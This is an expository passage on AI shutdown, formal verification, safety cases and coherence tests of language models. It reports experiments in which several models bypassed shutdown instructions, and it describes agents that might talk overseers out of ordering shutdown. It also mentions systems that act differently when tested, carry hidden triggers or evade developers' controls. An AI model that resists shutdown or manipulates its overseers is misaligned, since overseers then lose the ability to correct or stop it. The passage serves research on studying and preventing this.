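Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by ranking obedience strictly above the task. They first show that an agent can't be both useful and reliably open to shutdown if its utility adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of the task. They then make the value of shutting down depend on what the human has ordered, and give it priority over any amount of task value. In 2025, Aran Nayebi also proposed ranking safety strictly above the task, and an agent with either ranking violates continuity.

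Suppose someone has ordered the speech program to stop. Obeying scores 1 for obedience and 4 for the speech, while evading the order scores 0 and 9. If the designer makes obedience worth a fixed number of points, the program obeys only if that number is more than 5, and a more important task could outweigh it. If the designer gives obedience strict priority instead, the program obeys however important the task is. It is then also safe from sure loss in a finite decision tree, as is the agent that put survival before sweets, but the neutral agent is not.

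The designer must give priority both to obeying orders and to leaving people free to give them. If the priority covers only obedience, a program can talk the office manager out of giving the order without lowering its obedience score, and it will do so to get the higher expected score of 6.5. The designer must therefore specify what counts as interfering, which brings back the complicated concept that Thornley was trying to avoid. The priority must also cover successors, whose disobedience must count against the agent that built them.

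Strict priority for obedience can also keep the program from doing its task. If writing another paragraph lowered its chance of obeying a future order from 0.999999 to 0.999998, it would stop writing. The designer could tell it to ignore differences of one in a million, but a thousand such steps might add up to one in a thousand. Giving obedience a large finite weight is easier to work with. If speeches score from 0 to 10 and obedience scores 1,000, the program will never accept more than an extra 1% chance of disobeying for a better speech. The finite weight restores continuity and an ordinary utility function, and the designer can calculate the limit in advance.

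None of this helps if the agent has learned the wrong idea of obedience. If it believes that filing the order in a log counts as obeying, then evading the order also scores 1 for obedience, and the agent chooses the option with the better speech. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the human's instruction is a simple idea but hard to learn from data.

### What agents learn about shutdown

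*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) gives a reason to expect errors about shutdown in particular. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in a situation unlike any in training. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces a second function, which makes shutdown a mistake if the agent gives enough weight to future reward. Training can't distinguish the two functions, because they differ only in situations that the agent never met. If the agent is equally likely to learn either, the chance that it favours shutdown is at most one half, and falls as the number of states it can keep returning to grows.

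Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, and current AI models also apply lessons to new cases. The experiments with POST partly support him, since the language models applied what they learned from tossing coins to problems about paying. But Llama's reluctance shows that they may carry over the wrong lesson. Cullen and colleagues concede that training agents to satisfy POST robustly might be as hard as aligning them, but they expect it to be easier because the condition is simple and a trainer can observe exactly when shutdown occurred.

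Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of these solutions. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, but a request can change what an agent does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. A request to shut down is likewise evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will count ignoring the request as a harm. Thornley's proposal is a precaution against agents that don't care about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that imperfect alignment is much less extreme than the indifference an agent would need to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that nobody has shown such indifference to be likely.

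The experiments don't settle this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instruction explained how to comply. Thorstad takes this as evidence that clear requests with reasons mostly work, though nothing important was at stake in these tests.

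*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for testing agents on longer tasks by inserting a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded run and observing whether the agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks to check the operator's signature. This measures how an agent responds to a request, but not whether it would have given something up earlier to make the request less likely.

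## Proving properties of an AI agent

A shutdown test shows only how an agent responds to the requests made during the test. A designer needs a theorem to learn how it would respond in all other situations, including those too dangerous to stage.

Consider a robot that carries parcels around a small warehouse. People work in zone X, so the robot must never enter it.

```
        1        2        3        4
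  A    dry     start     dry      dry
  B    dry      wet      wet     zone X
  C    dry      goal     dry      dry
```

At each step, the robot stays where it is or tries to move one cell north, south, east or west. On a wet cell, it may slide one cell east whatever it tries. It has learned by trial and error that the quickest way from A2 to C2 is straight across B2. If it slides 1% of the time, it will slide twice in a row and end up in zone X on one delivery in 10,000. A test of 1,000 deliveries has a 90% chance of recording no entry, but a robot that makes 100,000 deliveries a year will enter the zone about ten times.

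### What testing misses

Longer tests give more assurance, but the assurance grows slowly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little too strong, because a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without an intervention. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about three million miles without one. Other drivers may also behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars, and the test doesn't measure how the car would perform then.

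Testing an AI system is also difficult because the system may behave differently when it detects a test, or someone may have hidden a trigger in it that testers have almost no chance of finding. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

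Computer engineers already use proofs where mistakes are hard to undo. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes a new processor architecture designed to prevent common memory errors. Ordinary testing checks only a tiny fraction of the paths a program can take, and any flaw in the architecture would appear in every chip that follows it. The team therefore wrote proofs of the architecture's main security properties and had a computer check every step.

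Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein made a similar argument about advanced AI in their 2014 research agenda for MIRI. They argued that a system more capable than its designers may behave well in tests but badly once it has new options, and that there may be no chance to correct it. They therefore wanted designers to understand in advance why a system should work, but they didn't expect proofs to give certainty about the real world.

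### When an agent has to trust its successor

Part of that agenda concerns agents that build better versions of themselves. Such an agent needs a general argument that whatever its more capable successor does will be safe. It can't check the successor by predicting each move, because an agent that could do this would already be as capable as the successor.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will act only on a proof in T, so the agent could show this by proving that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out that proof. If T includes basic arithmetic and can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P.

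The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Arithmetic can express such a sentence.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then P", since the two are equivalent.
2. T can check its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Combining this with the first step, T proves P.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
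4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". It can therefore prove "if T proves L, then P".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first two steps, T proves P.

If T could prove that all its proofs are reliable, Löb's theorem would apply to every sentence, and T would prove that 1 equals 2. For the agent, P might be "moving the crane tomorrow is safe". The agent can rely on its successor's future proof of P only if it can prove P today, so it would have to check all the successor's actions in advance.

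The agent could give its successor weaker axioms that T can prove reliable. But the successor would have to weaken them again for its own successor, so each generation could prove less. Human engineers can avoid the problem by using stronger axioms than the agent's, because Löb's theorem only prevents a system from proving its own reliability. Using probabilities also makes the problem less severe. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor trusts its own later prices, though this too holds only in the long run. Roughly, conditional on tomorrow's price for a sentence being above 70 cents, it values the sentence at 70 cents or more today.

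Another, more practical solution is to pass every command from the successor through a simple filter. The agent can then prove that the filter works without having to trust the successor's reasoning.

### Never enter zone X

To prove that the warehouse robot never enters zone X, we first need to state that rule precisely. In linear temporal logic, which has operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually", the rule is G(not in zone X). It divides the robot's possible histories into permitted and forbidden ones without ranking them any further, so nobody has to decide how many late parcels are as bad as one entry into zone X.

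Model checking determines whether a model of a system can ever break a given rule. The learned policy takes the robot from A2 to B2. The robot then reaches C2 or slides to B3, and from B3 it reaches C3 or slides into zone X. The checker therefore reports the path A2, B2, B3, X as a counterexample. It would find this path just as easily if the robot slid only once in a billion steps.

The method requires much more computation when a system has many parts. One robot has 12 possible positions on this grid, but ten robots have 12¹⁰ (about 62 billion) combinations of positions. In *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Hyland (2026) identifies this growth as one of the two main obstacles to wider use of model checking. The other is the difficulty of formally defining what makes a system correct.

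Synthesis constructs a policy from the rule. It treats the problem as a game in which the robot chooses its moves and the floor determines when it slides. We work backwards to find the cells from which no choice of moves guarantees that the robot stays out of zone X.

| Round | Cell ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B4 | It is zone X |
| 2 | B3 | The robot may slide into B4 |
| 3 | B2 | The robot may slide into B3 |

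The search ends there, because the robot can safely stay put on any dry cell. A robot that never moved would satisfy the rule, so we add F(at C2), which requires it to reach the goal. Under the synthesised policy, the robot goes through A1, B1 and C1 to C2. This takes four moves instead of two, but the robot is certain to arrive. In general, synthesis is much harder than checking. As Hyland notes, synthesis from linear temporal logic is complete for doubly exponential time, so designers need to keep their rules simple.

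### A shield around a learned policy

A synthesised policy does only what its rules require, while a learned policy may include useful behaviour that nobody could write down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) combines the two with a shield that lets the learned policy choose commands but blocks any that could lead to a violation.

The warehouse shield is a list of seven forbidden commands: south from A2, A3 and A4, east from B1, and north from C2, C3 and C4. The robot starts on a dry cell, every allowed command leads to another dry cell, and at least one command is always allowed. So the robot never enters zone X, however its policy was trained and whether or not any utility function fits its choices.

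Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for all safety rules, which are rules whose every violation happens by some definite moment, so a shield of this kind can't ensure that a parcel eventually arrives. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks a command only if some sequence of events consistent with the model could then break the rule whatever the agent did.

The model can be quite rough. In one example, a learner has to find an energy-efficient way to heat a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The designer knows only that up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each change. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank could reach 100 before it closed again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The learner works out the energy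 use for itself.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on small grids, a simulated car and an Atari game. They built the two grid shields in 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In most of the tests, shielding also made learning faster. But if the shield replaces unsafe commands with safe ones without any signal to the learner, the learner may keep giving unsafe commands, so the shield must stay on after training.

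Newer tools make the method easier to use. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid and calculates the lowest achievable probability of, say, ever touching lava. The designer can then choose how much risk the shield allows. With a limit of one in 1,000, our robot could cross B2, where the risk is one in 10,000 per crossing. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk over the robot's working life. After 10,000 crossings, the robot would have a 63% chance of having entered zone X at least once.

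A real warehouse also has no source code from which to generate a model. If water spreads to B1, the robot may slide to B2, then to B3 and into zone X, without giving a forbidden command. The proof remains valid, but only for a model that no longer matches the floor.

### Checking an agent's reasons

When engineers can't model the world well enough, they can still verify how an agent decides. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have done this for agents that choose by explicit rules. Many of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention design, in which the program stores its beliefs, its goals and its chosen actions. A rule might tell the robot to go south if it has the goal of delivering a parcel and believes the cell ahead is dry.

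The checker runs the agent's program with every combination of beliefs that its sensors could produce. It might verify that the robot never chooses to enter a cell it believes is wet. With ten yes-or-no beliefs, there are 1,024 combinations at each step, which a computer can easily check. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model of the floor, but it covers only the robot's choices given its beliefs. If a sensor wrongly reports that cell B2 is dry, the robot may enter it without breaking the rule.

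This method needs a program whose beliefs and reasons an engineer can read. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply look up which of them represent the belief that a cell is wet.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend these methods to much more capable systems under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their approach, a world model describes what the system's outputs would cause, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a limit on the probability of a violation, in a form that someone else can check. In the warehouse, the world model is the grid with its wet cells, the specification is the rule about zone X, and the verifier is the program that works backwards from that zone.

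The specification need not be a utility function. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that, as with Heitzig's aspirations, the system has no reason to seek more. They suggest specifying a self-driving car's behaviour with a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority. The ordering is only a pre-order, so it may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. A specification can therefore be precise and still contain preferential gaps.

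The world model need not give exact probabilities either. It can list several things a person might do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever one happens. The list resembles the maxmin agent's credal set.

The guarantee is weaker if the model may be wrong. Suppose the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in 1,000.

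Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one of the university's two projects aimed to verify AI systems that manage business processes, and the other aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Learning agents could coordinate these devices, but grid operators have not adopted them because the agents lack safety guarantees.

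ARIA has since decided to expand the programme's tools rather than build specialised AI models to use them. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that building specialised ones made little sense. ARIA now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, while its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* also mentions supply chains and clinical trials. Cybersecurity and microelectronics are sensible places to start, because engineers can describe software and circuits much more exactly than a hospital or an economy.

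### How far proofs reach

Software verification has progressed rapidly. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 1.2 million lines of proof about the encryption in Signal, a messaging app, and another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program matches its specification. The project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. An earlier proof of a single compiler took six years.

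A separate program checks each step of these proofs, so nobody had to trust the agents that wrote them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. People still have to check that the specification means what they intended. The agents flagged 1% of the code for human review.

Neural networks are much harder to verify. A typical property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input, such as the pixels of one photograph, changes the network's answer. Many verifiers track the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose two units copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges calculates that it lies between −1 and 1. Such a verifier never approves an unsafe network,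 but it may fail to approve a safe one. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately can give a tighter result, but the number of cases soon becomes enormous in a large network.

*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web page from the Delegation Risk Framework, puts the limit of formal verification at about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. Even for a small network, a proof that it still recognises a stop sign when a few pixels of the photograph change doesn't show that a car will stop. A comparable property is hard even to state for a system that writes advice.

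Another approach replaces the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. He says the program was then proved to add any numbers correctly, and he calls this a toy example. Nobody knows whether what a large language model has learned can be written as a program short enough to verify.

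### Programs that no one can check

Rice's theorem establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a robot's controller might count as safe if it never drives the robot into zone X. For any program Q, we can write a controller that runs Q and then drives the robot into zone X. This controller is safe only if Q never finishes, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such controllers are safe could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem is sometimes taken to show that verifying AI is impossible, but it only rules out an algorithm that works for every program.

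But a designer doesn't have to verify every program. She can write one that is easy to verify and reject any that her tools can't check. She can even use the controller that runs Q, as long as she puts a shield around it. If Q finishes, the shield will block the command to enter zone X, so she doesn't need to know whether Q will finish.

### Worlds that no one can model

The lack of good models is a more serious problem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, a system could get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about the real world.

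Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect physics would not be enough to prove a system safe, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, but a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to show that none of the system's permitted plans does harm.

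A guarantee that covers everything people might do can be impossible to give, or can make the agent less useful. If a warehouse worker may walk in any direction at any time, she may walk into the robot, so no policy can guarantee that they never collide. The designer could require only that the robot is never moving when they touch, but it would then have to stop whenever someone came near, and in a busy warehouse it might deliver very little. To let the robot deliver more, the designer has to assume something about how people behave, and the guarantee fails if they behave differently.

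Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model learned from data is safe. Suppose one in 1,000 of the robot's recorded moves starts on a wet cell, and it slides on 1% of those. A model that treats the whole floor as dry would predict 99.999% of moves correctly, but a shield built from it would let the robot walk into B3. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct them when they don't match what happens. This might catch the mistake, though perhaps only after the robot had slid.

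### Rules that leave something out

A specification may also omit what matters. Our robot could obey its rule while pushing a loaded trolley into zone X. The designer can add a rule about trolleys, but she can't list every way of hurting someone, and "never cause harm" is too vague for a verifier to check. A measurable substitute may leave something out too, as the charity's score did by counting only money. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to criticise draft specifications and find cases where two drafts conflict. They also note that it can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, we can define a collision between cars even though we can't define exactly what counts as a picture of a pedestrian.

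They recommend starting with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the forbidden sequences are on a fixed list, the problem is comparing strings of letters. Proving that a new sequence is harmless is much harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proposals which depend on predicting biology in this way would need something like a thousand years of progress. He welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. On present evidence he is right, because the Signal and CHERI proofs concern objects that people designed to be exact, while the worst dangers of AI involve people, societies and living things.

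### Safety cases

Developers of the most capable models therefore don't offer proofs that the models are safe. Some have begun working on safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

A safety case can combine a proof with other evidence. For the warehouse, the main claim might be that the robot enters zone X on at most one day in 100,000. The shield's proof rules this out on every day when the floor map is correct. Inspection records might show that staff miss a new wet patch on one day in 1,000, and trials with an empty zone X might show that the robot slides into it on at most one in 100 of those days. Multiplying the two rates gives the claimed figure. Anyone who doubts it can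 challenge a specific part, perhaps by asking whether staff miss more patches on busy days, when the robot makes the most trips.

Such figures are much harder to find for a frontier AI model, since nobody has long records of how often it would deceive its developers or evade their controls. OpenAI took up the subject in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Earlier that year, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Regulators can learn from such a document what a company does about risks, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave.

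### What a proof of coherence would add

A designer could also try to prove that an agent is coherent. If a travel agency's program uses a table to choose between every pair of 12 destinations, a computer can look for cycles by checking all 220 groups of three. If it finds none, the table is consistent. An AI system that accepts any request in ordinary language has no such table, so researchers can only measure its consistency on samples.

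A complete proof that the warehouse robot is coherent would help a designer predict its choices only if she also knew its utilities and probabilities. The proof would not show that the robot is safe, since the spiteful tour guide is coherent too. A shielded robot would stay out of zone X even if it had cyclic preferences about which parcel to carry first and wasted the whole morning swapping parcels.

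A designer worried about sure loss can instead include a rule against it in the specification. Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. This rule depends only on the agent's preferences and the offers so far, so a shield that records those offers could enforce it, under the same assumptions as Thornley's proof.

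## Testing the consistency of current AI models

Researchers test whether a language model is consistent by asking it many related questions and looking for contradictions in its answers. The theorems about sure loss assume exact consistency, so they don't apply to a model with even one contradiction. The size of the contradictions determines how much an exploiter could gain.

### Contradictions in a shopping basket

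Economists designed the standard consistency test for shoppers. Suppose a program buys groceries for an office in two successive weeks, with numbers taken from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026).

| | Tea | Bread | Milk | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in week 1 | $2 | $1 | $4 | | |
| Price in week 2 | $2 | $3 | $1 | | |
| Basket bought in week 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $11 | $7 |
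| Basket bought in week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $8 | $9 |

In week 1, the program bought basket A for $11 when basket B cost $8, which reveals a preference for A. In week 2, it bought B for $9 when A cost $7, which reveals a preference for B. If the program always prefers having more, no single utility function fits both purchases.

The same idea applies to longer chains. If a chain of purchases reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, the program must never have bought B when A was cheaper. Economists call this condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, increasing in every good, that each purchase maximises within its budget.

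This function only ranks baskets, so passing the test doesn't show that the program maximises expected utility. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a corresponding condition for expected utility in 2015, but Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, found no study that had applied it to a language model.

The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures how serious a contradiction is. The program's first purchase implies that it would pay at least $3 to have the first basket instead of the second. Its second purchase implies that it would pay at least $2 to swap back. A dealer who charged for both swaps would make $5 from a program that spends $20, so the index is 0.25. For a longer record, the index is the average over all its cycles. With 25 purchases, there are over a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, so Kader estimates the average from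 a random sample.

Another measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is the fraction to which we must shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. Here it is 7/9, or about 0.78, because below that level the $7 basket no longer counts as affordable in week 2. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-3.5 in 2023, with choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The model's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. People rarely avoid contradictions entirely. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses data in which only 20 of 154 people made 50 choices without one.

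The GPT-3.5 tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which made them easier to pass. In the extreme case, where prices stay fixed and only the budget changes, a shopper who always spends the whole budget can't violate GARP, whatever they buy.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Stated probabilities allow a more direct test, because a researcher can treat them as betting prices and look for a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this with fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would be in a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its other answers.

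In one case, the stated probability was 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for one or the other. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, which is 78.33%. A bettor could buy a $100 ticket on each of the first two events for a total of $78.33, and sell a $100 ticket on the third for $81.67. The payouts would cancel, leaving a profit of $3.34 whatever the stock did, or about 1.1% of the three tickets' total stake of $300.

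A linear program finds the most profitable set of bets on all 14 questions. Its result also measures how far the answers are from coherence. In the example, the smallest change that would remove the Dutch book is to move each of the three probabilities by 1.11 percentage points.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.005%. Chance was not the main cause for GPT-OSS-120B either, since it gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time.

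GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less coherent when the user expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some of these remarks might count as evidence about the stock, but evidence should still lead to coherent probabilities. The incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one request, but different users will usually ask them separately.

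These results do provide a limited guarantee. Once a model has given its answers, the linear program proves that no set of bets on them can lock in more than the calculated profit. For GPT-OSS-120B, a bettor with total stakes of $1,000 could lock in only about $2 on average. Adding questions can raise this limit but cannot lower it, and the limit rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks. Rewording a question can also change the answers, and therefore the limit.

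A designer could remove the remaining loss by replacing the model's answers with the nearest coherent set before anyone bets on them. The converse of the Dutch book theorem would then rule out a guaranteed loss from bets on the listed events. This protection comes from the correcting program, so it doesn't depend on what the model was trained to do.

An earlier study by Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts of related events, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. By Andrews's account, they found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length before answering, and the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Later work found that training models to forecast correctly reduced these inconsistencies, though the training did not target them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds a check on whether a model gives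 one event the same probability under two descriptions. The paper counts every inconsistency as a complete failure, because a bettor could raise the stakes without limit.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) argues that language models will fail such tests for a more basic reason. It proves that a model's probabilities for producing sentences can't obey the probability axioms. For example, a model might continue a text with "it will rain" 30% of the time and "it will not rain" 20% of the time. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but the model must also give some probability to every other continuation. The paper concludes that language models will make bad bets. However, the chance that a model produces a sentence is different from the probability it states when someone asks whether the sentence is true. A model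 that states a probability of 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation is coherent on that pair, however it distributes probability over sentences.

### Better options that lose

Researchers usually test a model's preferences by asking which of two outcomes it would prefer. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improved one of the outcomes step by step to see whether the model's choices changed accordingly. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. A ladder might run from saving one species to saving a thousand. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same.

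| Model | Picks the better of two versions | Ladder comparisons with no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised the better of two versions of an outcome when they compared them directly, but their choices often did not follow that order when they compared the versions with a different outcome. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering improved consistency more than using a larger model did. Reversals were more common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for those about life and species.

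The test is strict in that a single changed answer out of 20 can produce a reversal, but a model that rejects every version of an outcome still passes. This may partly explain Claude Opus 4.6's high score. Its choices changed little as the outcomes improved, and with reasoning it had the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend.

Ajayi and colleagues took their outcomes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which had reached a more favourable conclusion about coherence. In the earlier study, 23 models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models were more decisive, and a utility function fitted their choices better. The chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% when each choice is made by coin toss.

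The fitted model allows for inconsistency. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve and predicts that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher draw. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and a variance of 0.5 each, the better one should win 84% of the time. A language model that chose the worse outcome 16% of the time would fit perfectly. The theorems about money pumps don't allow for inconsistency. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million groups of three, so even a 0.1% cycle rate would mean about 20,000 cycles that an exploiter could look for.

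The two studies are therefore compatible. A smooth rising curve also fit the ladder results very well, with an average fit of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A utility function is a good summary of which outcomes these models tend to choose, but it leaves out the reversals that a dealer would use.

Forced choices reveal little about completeness in the sense of the four axioms. Mazeika and colleagues measure it partly by how decisive a model is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures it by how little probability the model gives to answers other than the options on offer. The small-improvement test is meant to separate indifference from a preferential gap, but neither of these measures does so. The ladders could supply the improved options for that test, but the models in Ajayi and colleagues' experiment mostly chose one side nearly every time, so there is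 little sign of gaps.

Fewer studies cover lotteries, which the independence and continuity axioms depend on. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on all four axioms. According to Andrews, violations were widespread but became less common when models reasoned for longer. The models also avoided unknown probabilities, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn.

### One ranking or several

The contradictions could be random errors around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city had more people and which isotope had a longer half-life, and they chose whom a runaway car should hit.

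Under the usual assumptions about random error, an AI model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than a single ranking with random errors could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

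Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each of which is consistent. Suppose a model answers each question by picking one of the three directors on Bales's board at random and using that director's ranking. It will then choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and will choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often. If it starts with X and a dealer offers it Z, then Y, then X again for a penny each time, it will accept all three trades 8 times in 27. But if it picks a director once and keeps to that ranking throughout the conversation, it will never complete the cycle. The experiment used separate questions, so it can't show which of these would happen.

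Several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. But one ranking was enough for Gemma 3 12B on the jokes, cities and isotopes, so its inconsistencies there must have some other source. The results for cities and isotopes also show that a model can be inconsistent when it is judging facts, with no preferences involved.

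Inconsistency can affect users as well as the model. Some programs ask a language model how much a person would pay for various items, then use the answers to build a utility function for that person. If the model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. A program that maximised a function fitted to such answers would be coherent but might serve the customer badly.

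### Predictable without being exact

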